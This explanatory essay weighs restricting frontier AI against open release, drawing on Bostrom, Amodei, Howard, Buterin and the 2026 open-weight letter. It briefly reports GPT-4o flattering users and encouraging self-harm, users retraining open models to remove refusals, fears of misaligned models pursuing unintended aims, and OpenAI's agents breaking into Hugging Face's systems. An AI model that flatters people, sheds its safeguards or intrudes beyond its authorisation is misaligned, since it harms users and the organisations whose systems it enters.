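# Wide public access to capable AI and its use for narrow ideological or self-interested ends

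## What the tools are, who can use them, and what counts as a narrow goal

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) moved from research laboratories into ordinary households in about four years. Anyone with a phone can now use a free system that writes, translates, programs and looks things up, and can pay a modest monthly fee to have it work unattended. Most of what people do with these systems is harmless or useful, but some users want to force a minority cause on their neighbours or enrich themselves at other people's expense, and they can use the same systems to do so. People disagree about how to respond, because the obvious remedy, limiting the strongest systems to a small group, requires deciding who belongs in that group.

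### Closed and open-weight models

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training on text, images and other data. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets people use the model only through a service it controls, where they send requests and get answers back. The American company OpenAI does this with the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and alter it, and nobody can recall it.

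OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses one of each to show how the difference affects a developer's ability to fix a fault after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI could have done little more than publish a corrected version. People download that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and OpenAI cannot stop those copies from working.

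Safeguards, the measures developers take to stop a model from helping with harm, depend on the same difference. A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, and watch accounts for abuse. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the training should produce a refusal. If it fails, a filter may still block the answer, and the developer may close the user's account. Most of these safeguards work only while users have to go through the developer to reach the model, which they don't with an open-weight model. A user can switch off the filters that come with it, as Casper and colleagues point out, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Thousands of open-weight text models already in circulation are versions that people have altered to remove the refusals.

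Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set changes quickly. GPT-4o was once a frontier model, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is one in December 2026. *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, a 2023 UK Government forecast, similarly defines frontier AI as AI that matches or exceeds "today's most advanced models". A frontier model can be open or closed by definition, but in practice the leading ones are closed, and open-weight models follow some months behind.

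Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with the other means available to them. If a man with a grudge against his local council can write 10 letters of complaint in an evening with a word processor and 200 with a chatbot, his uplift is the extra 190 letters. A trained chemist who asks a chatbot something her own textbooks explain may get no uplift.

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to that already posed by existing models and other tools. Because this baseline already includes AI, a tool can give large uplift but carry little marginal risk. If a company publishes a model that writes convincing scam emails, and a dozen free models already write them just as well, scammers gain a good deal from AI but almost nothing from this release. However, when each release is judged separately, a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, can greatly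 increase what people are able to do without any single one looking dangerous.

### How many people use AI, and what an agent can do for them

ChatGPT and Gemini each have more than a billion users, though the counts overlap because many people use more than one service. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, gives a second-hand figure of about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February. About one in twelve of them pays. OpenAI itself gives a less precise figure, "more than 1 billion", in *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, and uses advertising to help pay for the free tier. Google's rival app, Gemini, gained 350 million monthly users in a year to pass a billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

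Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people, or more than 900 million, used AI in the first quarter of the year, up from 16.3% the quarter before. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st. Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised records of use on its own platforms, which it scales up to whole populations. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Even allowing for a large error, most working-age adults were not yet using AI early in 2026, so the effects of wide access on society are still incomplete.

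The services included in a subscription have changed more than the number of subscribers. An AI agent carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. OpenAI launched its consumer agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for people on its $100-a-month plan and extended them to the $20 plan on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases within whatever accounts the user has connected. Computing cost had been the obstacle to wider access, but OpenAI told reporters that one of its newer models does the harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of what its earlier top model cost.

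OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes everyday tasks that a Dot can do. It can notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or start a refund request once the user approves it. It can also rearrange volunteers' shifts at an event, or build a website for a small business and then keep looking for customers. Finding prospects, scheduling volunteers and writing to strangers are also much of the daily work of a pressure group or a dubious sales operation. Someone who wanted that work done at scale used to need staff or followers, and had to convince them that it was worth doing. Having to convince people was an unplanned check on such projects, and agents weaken it by doing some of the work themselves.

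### Narrow goals

A narrow goal is an aim that serves one person or group, or one group's doctrine, at the expense of people who have not agreed to it. Some narrow goals are ideological. People who pursue these want a belief to prevail, and may gain nothing from it or even give up money and liberty for it. Other narrow goals are self-interested, and serve the wealth, position or convenience of whoever pursues them. Many people have both motives. People can pursue either kind of goal by lawful or unlawful means, which gives four combinations. The cases in the table are hypothetical.

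| | Lawful | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | A dozen residents who believe that nobody should drink have an agent write a separate objection to every bar licence in the county, under their own names, until applicants give up. | A man who believes that industrial society must end uses a model to plan the sabotage of an electricity substation. |
| Self-interested | A property company has an agent appeal against every tax valuation it receives, fair or not, so that more of the bill falls on owners who have no time to appeal. | A swindler clones a young woman's voice and telephones her grandparents to ask for bail money. |

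Officials focus mostly on the uses in the right-hand column. When the UK Government gave examples of how people might exploit the technology, it listed fraud, impersonation, ransomware and voice cloning by criminals, and recruitment and attack planning by terrorists. The uses in the left-hand column are harder to deal with because they break no rules. Citizens and companies are entitled to send each of these objections and appeals, so a safeguard that looks for criminal requests won't stop them. The damage comes from the number sent. Licensing offices and tax tribunals cope because complaining takes effort, which most people make only when they are serious.

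Holding a minority view is not a narrow goal, and neither is wanting money. Votes for women was once a minority cause, and it advanced in large part by winning people's agreement. A baker who opens a shop for profit serves customers who choose to buy from her. Her rival across the street loses trade without consenting to it, so "expense" cannot sensibly cover every loss. It is better read as covering losses people suffer because someone deceived them, forced them, wore them down or shifted a burden onto them, rather than because others freely chose differently. The line is not sharp. The temperance campaigners in the table would reply that they are using a right the law gives everybody, and they would be correct up to some number of objections.

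Someone can break the law in pursuit of a goal that isn't narrow. For example, a journalist who uses AI to get around a dictatorship's censors commits an offence there, but her work benefits her readers.

In a 2023 forecast, the UK Government wrote that generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or sound) "allows potentially anyone to pose a threat", and that political activists and lone actors would likely use it for "ideological, political and personal purposes". The forecast looked ahead to 2025 and drew on research, intelligence assessments and expert opinion. The government was more confident that the technology would keep lowering the barriers for unskilled attackers, which it thought almost certain. It also expected generative AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones, and thought the need for physical supplies would still hold back sophisticated attacks. The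 prediction about activists covers any use for these purposes, successful or not, so an activist who asks a chatbot to draft a political leaflet would fulfil it. The forecast is good evidence of what officials feared in 2023, but not of how much harm followed.

### Two routes to harm

AI can serve narrow goals when many people each gain a little power (diffusion) or when a few people gain a lot of power before others do (concentration).

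The risk from diffusion depends on the number of users. If one user in a million (an invented proportion) wanted to do something seriously destructive and had so far lacked only the skill, there would be 1,200 such people among 1.2 billion users, and no developer could identify them in advance. Modest uplift to each would be enough for the total to matter. In the lawful cases, diffusion can cause problems without bad intentions. If every property owner in a city has an AI agent file an appeal, the tribunal is overwhelmed even though each owner acted reasonably.

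Concentration works through the gap between those who have a capability and those who do not. Suppose one firm has a model that can find software flaws no other model or engineer can find. It could break into its competitors' systems, or trade on what it read there. Once the competitors and the software's makers have the same model, they can find and fix the flaws, and the firm loses most of its advantage even though the model is as powerful as before. Small gaps like this open all the time. OpenAI's $100 subscribers had Dots for about two months before the $20 subscribers did, presumably with little effect. A gap between a government and its citizens, or between a company and the officials who regulate it, would matter much more.

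Widening access therefore worsens harm by diffusion, since it puts the tools in more hands, and may make harm by concentration less likely, since it narrows the gap. Casper and colleagues attribute both effects to people being able to use and adapt open-weight models without central control. This spreads research and power more widely, but it also leaves no one able to monitor misuse. Restricting access keeps the tools from people planning sabotage or fraud, but leaves them with a few firms and officials who may have narrow goals of their own.

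Publishing a model may not close the gap between its developer and the public, or protect people from misuse. Running a model on a large scale takes machines that most people don't have, and the UK Government expected researchers, funding, hardware and data to stay concentrated in private firms even as open models spread. A developer can also release last year's model and keep this year's for itself, which gives the public more than it had but leaves the gap as wide as before. And some capabilities favour attackers so heavily that giving everyone the same tool protects nobody. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, other people could not defend themselves just by having the same model.

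People take four main views of this tension. The first group would restrict access to the strongest models, because they fear the spread of AI most and think developers can keep dangerous users out. The second wants open release, because they think misuse adds less harm than critics of open release suppose and that control by a few companies is itself a danger. The third most fears whoever gets powerful AI first, whether a company, a government or a small group inside one. The fourth expects the tools to spread whatever anyone does, and would focus on strengthening society's defences. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts: how much AI adds to harmful acts that people could already commit, how long a leading developer stays ahead, whether limits on closed models stop the people they are aimed at, and whether anyone can release an open-weight model safely.

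## The case for restricting access

The argument for restricting access to the strongest models starts from the general claim that some technological abilities are too destructive for everyone to have, even if most people would use them well. The best-known version is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

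Bostrom's main example is an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but other physicists would soon discover it, and he could hardly persuade them to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could close physics departments and confiscate batteries and glass, but some people would still have the materials. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities.

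Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everybody condemns, or reliably solve problems that need worldwide cooperation. People also have widely varying motives, and a few of them, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

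A weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is not very easy to make, provided a single use does enough damage. Most cities would probably survive if a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one crude nuclear bomb. But Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. This is why people who want to restrict AI focus so much on biology.

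AI matters here because it can give people skills they lack. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the public has been safer because people with the skill to kill many strangers seldom want to. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner usually lacks the training and discipline. There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who hated modern technology, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both pursued a narrow ideological goal to an extreme. Amodei fears that a model able to guide an average person through months of laboratory work would make such attackers much more common.

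### The arithmetic of many users

Bostrom thinks a small fraction of people would want to cause mass destruction out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it and that no punishment would deter them.

Suppose each of N people independently has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that one particular person does not is 1-p. The chance that nobody does is (1-p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1-(1-p)^N. The values of p in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured p.

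| People with access | p = one in 10 million | p = one in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 63% |

The chance of at least one disaster depends almost entirely on the expected number of disasters, which is the number of people with access (N) multiplied by each person's chance of causing one (p). Cutting N by a factor of 100 therefore helps almost exactly as much as cutting p by a factor of 100. Restricting access lowers N, while safeguards on a widely available model are meant to lower p. Yearly risks also add up, so a 9.5% chance each year becomes a 63% chance over ten years.

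The assumption of independence is false, because people imitate each other and respond to the same events. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody is tempted, and that in the tenth, perhaps after a notorious attack, everyone's p is ten times its average. With 100 million people and an average p of one in 10 million, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is about 10%, compared with over 99.99% if people acted independently, but the bad year would bring about 100 disasters. Imitation makes quiet years more likely, but it also makes attacks more likely to come all at once, when hospitals and police are least able to cope. Bostrom expects imitation because, after one such attack, everybody would know that it could be done.

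The assumption of a fixed p is a bigger problem. Differences between individuals matter little, because only the total counts, but the next 100 million users may not resemble the first million. If the first million are professionals with careers to protect, then on Amodei's argument the average p rises as access widens. If the most determined attackers get the tools early whatever the rules, wider access adds less risk than the table suggests. Police, vaccines and safeguards also change p over time.

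And p could be tiny. If it were one in 10 trillion, a billion users would have only a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster each year. Amodei considers a version of this the best objection to his view. Most people who want to kill at random may not have the patience for a project lasting months, and a disease might infect the attacker and can't easily be aimed at chosen victims. He replies that ideological terrorists do prepare for long periods, as the September 11 hijackers did, and that the motive has to appear only once. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes possible, but sees a serious risk over a few years and millions of people.

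The economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely, extreme cases. His complaint about evidence is fair. The formula shows how risk grows with the number of users, but it requires a value for p, which is a guess for the worst disasters.

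The arithmetic also implies that mild restrictions would achieve little. Nobody knows in advance whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take one attacker, hundreds or many thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one, and Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the risk by just 5% or 10%. He is discussing attempts to improve people's motives, but the same reasoning applies to access. Excluding half the users of a dangerous tool would barely help, whereas going from hundreds of millions of users to a few thousand vetted ones might. Few people would accept such a severe limit on ordinary chatbots, so the argument works best for a small number of dangerous capabilities.

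This argument is weaker for lawful uses such as the mass tax appeals described earlier. Bostrom puts damage that builds up from many small, profitable acts in a separate category, and his example is a worse version of global warming. He suggests that saving less than 1% of income might tempt half of humanity into such an act. But this damage accumulates slowly enough for a government to identify those causing it and penalise them afterwards, so it gives much less reason to keep the tool from everyone.

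### When the most optimistic developer decides

Dangerous tools can spread even if nobody means any harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can take some action without the others' agreement. Each person estimates the action's value with some error. If the action is harmful, most will probably see that and hold back, but one overestimate is enough for it to happen. For example, many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin decided that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

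The formula is the same as for malicious users, but p is now the chance that a well-meaning person makes a mistake. In the paper's example, the true value of the action is -1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person then wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten. The group acts too often, even though nobody in the model is reckless or biased, because the most optimistic member's judgment is enough for the action to go ahead.

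Developers of open-weight models are in this position. If ten companies have models of similar ability and nine decide that publishing the weights would be too dangerous, the tenth can still make that ability public by publishing its own. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when an action is irreversible. Nobody can recall published weights, but a company that wrongly keeps a model closed can publish it the next year. The first release matters most because later releases of equally capable models add little risk.

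The paper suggests that people share their evidence before deciding, take a vote, or defer to an institution with authority over the question. It also suggests that they set a higher bar for acting on their own judgement. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if their own estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. Scientists have sometimes shown this kind of restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until a conference agreed on guidelines the following February.

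The same reasoning also applies to the design of restrictions. If any one of ten regulators could block a release, the most pessimistic would decide for everyone, and the public would lose models that do more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Deciding jointly avoids both errors better than giving everyone a veto.

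History offers some evidence against deferring to the group. The paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the paper's model assumes that everyone wants the same thing, and slaveholders and Tubman did not. But AI companies don't fit that assumption either. They compete for customers and prestige, which could lead one to publish an AI model it privately considers risky. Because of the curse, a bad release could happen even if every company had good intentions, and commercial pressure may make one more likely.

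### Amodei's position in July 2026

In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei set out what he would and would not restrict. American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 77 organisations had signed an open letter defending open-weight models, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting the ban. Amodei answered that the company had never advocated one, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

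Of the two "nightmare scenarios" Amodei described, the one that worries him most is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds more powerful models than the United States has and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This would not require open release, since a government could train such a model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. Although Amodei is a leading advocate of limits on diffusion, his worry here is about concentration.

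Amodei's second scenario is that people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models have serious alignment problems and pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier here because they are harder to monitor and safeguard. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026) adds that users can train an open-weight model further on virology papers, which makes it more capable in the field where people fear it most. Even so, Amodei rejects the proposed ban as useless against this danger, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

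He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. China makes few such chips itself, and Amodei argues that it can't build stronger models than America's without them.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
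- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because it too has an interest in preventing biological attacks. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics dispute the other two measures, arguing that chip controls mainly speed up the growth of China's own chip industry and that distillation is a legitimate technique.

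Of these measures, testing would most directly affect what the public can use. It would apply equally to open and closed models, but failing a test would have different consequences. The developer of a closed model could add a filter and try again, but the developer of an open-weight model might have to withhold the weights, since users can remove filters. Amodei can therefore oppose a general ban on open-weight models while supporting a process that would keep some of them from being published.

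Amodei also disagreed with the open letter's claim that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, and biology was his main example. A capable enough model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials. Defending against the virus would take years even in the best case, as the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines showed. In his January essay, he explained that a disease spreads by itself, whereas governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. As evidence that other barriers are weak too, he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 influenza virus. He is more hopeful about computer security, where investment might let defenders keep up. His argument for restriction is therefore much stronger for biology than for AI in general,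 and he concedes that better technology could eventually favour the defence in biology as well.

### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it stands to gain if governments make open models harder to publish. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, has made this charge since at least October 2025. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes him accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means persuading a government to adopt rules that protect established companies from competitors.

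By July 2026 Anthropic had large commercial interests to protect. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that the company was valued at $965 billion and was preparing to go public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

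Amodei acknowledged in the Anthropic statement that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal". When Sacks repeated the charge in August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to back rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Kahn thinks that regulation and competition can coexist, and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

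The exemptions answer only part of the charge. They would help a startup with a modest model, but not the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear, a company that publishes weights good enough to take its customers. Controls on chips and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But Amodei argued against the measure that would have protected his company most directly, and he had been warning about biological misuse long before Kimi K3 appeared. His interest doesn't affect whether a pathogen spreads faster than a vaccine, but it is a good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to write and run the tests.

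### Would it take surveillance of everyone?

Bostrom accepts that rules for a few companies can't keep a dangerous ability from every individual forever. If a technology capable of destroying civilization needs only common materials and the knowledge of how to make it has spread, he thinks the only general protection is to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack.

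Bostrom describes what such surveillance might involve. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. The Orwellian name is deliberate. AI would classify what the wearer is doing and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send police or a drone. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

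Bostrom warns that such a surveillance system could protect despots from rebellion, or let a dominant ideology impose itself on every part of life and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. Even a system built for emergencies and kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever next came to power. Whoever controlled it could pursue a narrow goal more thoroughly than any lone attacker. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use it, but he doesn't know how well that would work in practice, and he reaches no overall conclusion on whether the protection would be worth the danger. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects worldwide state surveillance even on the assumption that black balls exist.

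Supporters of restricting AI can reply that early limits are a way to avoid ever facing that choice. The glass-and-battery example involves nothing scarce to control, but training a frontier model still takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, so a government can supervise a few developers instead of billions of people. Bostrom recommends a similar approach to DNA synthesis, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and the public could not buy the machines. A closed model likewise leaves its developer in control of access. Once the developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, that control is lost, and a government that wants to prevent misuse has to watch the users or the materials they need.

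This reply is persuasive only while dangerous models remain expensive to build. If a university department could train one, supervising a few large companies would no longer be enough. Closed models also involve some surveillance. A developer has to screen all its customers' conversations to catch the rare customer who is planning an attack, and many customers tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend.

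## The case for open release

Supporters of open release agree that some people will abuse powerful tools, but they point out that the people in charge of a restricted model may abuse it too. They therefore think the public is safer when no company or government has tools that everyone else lacks, and when the many people with ordinary motives can use AI to protect themselves from the few who mean harm.

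### The letter of July 2026

The companies that signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Anthropic declined to sign, begin their case with competition. Training a model is expensive, but once a developer publishes the weights, others can build on the model without paying to train it again. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing time for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. A small clinic that wants to summarise patients' notes could not afford that, but it might afford to run the finished model. Several firms can also sell access to the same open model, which makes it hard for any of them to overcharge. However, Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to increase the small number of companies that supply chips and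 computing power.

The signatories also want customers to control the systems they depend on. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep its data in-house and adapt the model to its work, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes how Anthropic, as a supplier, altered a model's behaviour without telling users, then reversed course after researchers objected. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

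On safety, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. A hospital's security staff, for example, can use a model to look for weaknesses in their network before a criminal does. Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 the same piece of faulty code, and both identified the flaw. They also point out that a closed developer can't easily tell whether such a request comes from an attacker or a defender, so filters strict enough to stop attackers also turn defenders away. Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

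But this argument supports only giving defenders good tools, and a developer could do that by giving a strong closed model only to security teams. Supporters of openness can reply that defenders include every school, clinic and small business, and that no developer could vet them all. Amodei rejects the more general claim that broad access favours defenders, mainly because of biology.

The signatories also favour open release because it allows outside inspection. Researchers who have the weights can test a model in ways its developer did not think of or would rather not publicise. The signatories compare this with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and correct. The comparison somewhat overstates how easy open-weight models are to inspect, because weights are billions of numbers whose meaning is mostly obscure. Kapoor and colleagues add that some kinds of research, such as tracing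 where a model's biases come from, also require the training data, which developers who publish weights often keep private.

Finally, the signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If someone stole one, or it went wrong in a way that outsiders couldn't detect, everybody who depended on it could suffer at once. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two processor security flaws that exposed a huge number of computers because so many used chips of similar design. Open models reduce this danger only if people use different ones. When thousands of products are built from one popular open model, they may all have the same hidden fault.

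The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They don't mention biological weapons, where these risks would matter most. They conclude that governments should base protections on demonstrated harms rather than prohibit open weights. They also ask for public investment in computing power and shared data for researchers. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

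### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

Nvidia and Microsoft led the call for open-weight AI models a week after the release of Kimi K3 (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). The first version, which Nvidia published, had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. By 2 August there were 235 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and the list on Microsoft's website later grew to about 270.

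Most of these organisations have money at stake. Nvidia makes the chips needed to run AI models, so it profits when more people run them. Forlini (2026) adds in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, which could make users of open models its main customers. Replit sells software tools built on other companies' models, so it benefits from cheaper models. Its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that many customers use to run open models, and the venture capital firms on the list own shares in companies that use them.

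The signatures of Google and OpenAI are harder to explain, since Axios notes that both still depend on selling closed models. They seem to have signed against their own interests, which would make their support better evidence. But Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have been more worried about the government deciding which models any company can offer. OpenAI had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and in June the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Signing also commits a company to very little, and neither firm promised to publish the weights of its best model.

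Anthropic's critics accuse it of presenting self-interest as concern for public safety, and the same suspicion applies to the letter. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence that the argument is right, particularly since people with no financial interest in selling chips had made much of the same argument years earlier.

### Power that spreads and power that collects

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the political argument for open release in July 2023. Researchers, many with links to OpenAI and Google, had just proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly a licence to develop them. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) replies that such rules would create the concentration of power that makes AI dangerous.

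He starts from the fact that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can be used for almost anything. No developer can guarantee that it will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow, supervised service. The developer's staff still have the full model and can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build the next one faster, which increases their lead.

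If only a few people have full access to capable AI, everyone who wants money or power has a reason to join them. Howard thought a large company could train its own model, for about $100 million at the time. Others could steal a developer's weights, bribe one of its employees, or seek a job there or at the licensing board. So the people with full access would increasingly be those with the most money or the fewest scruples, and everybody else would face them with weaker tools. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, an earlier essay by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), similarly argues that the greatest risks of technology come from the people who control it.

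Howard argues that licensing is unnecessary if AI stops improving, and does modest damage by protecting established firms, but that if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing hands it to a small group. He therefore thinks licensing does the most harm in the future its supporters have in mind.

Howard argues that restrictions would create a dangerous monopoly and also that they can't work, because weights are easy to copy. These claims are in some tension, since there is no monopoly if everyone can get a copy. The argument is strongest if the model leaks only partially, so that criminal gangs and foreign governments obtain it while schools and hospitals obey the law and go without. That is plausible, but it is also a reason for developers to guard their weights better.

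Howard would regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. Anyone who used a model to hurt others would be legally liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass an inspection. In a 2024 statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Howard adds that if toolmakers were liable for what their users do, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make such tools. Legal liability works reasonably well against a property company or a spammer with money to lose. It works much less well against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who don't expect to live long enough to be tried.

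Howard also credits the Enlightenment with showing that societies became better off when they stopped reserving education and the vote for an elite, and he expects most people to use AI "to create, and to protect". He is surely right about most people, but a large group of users will include rare exceptions, and the well-meaning majority helps only if it can stop them. He thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1%. AI has since advanced much faster than that estimate implied, which weakens his advice to wait and learn, but not his argument about who would hold the power.

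Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares Howard's fear of concentration but has less faith in openness alone. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that rulers' power has always been limited by their need for other people's help. A despot had to rely on local officials who could not watch everyone, and on soldiers who might refuse to fire. AI and robots could take over these jobs. OpenAI was then serving more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar tools would let 500 people, or a board of five, keep control of a whole country. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him objecting to plans to save the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

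Buterin asked his followers on three platforms whether they would prefer a monopoly on a technology too dangerous for everyone to have, or a ten-year delay for everybody. Large majorities chose the delay, whichever of three possible monopolists he named. People who follow a cryptocurrency founder probably distrust central authority more than most, so the result is weak evidence about public opinion. But it does show that someone can oppose control by a few without wanting immediate release to all.

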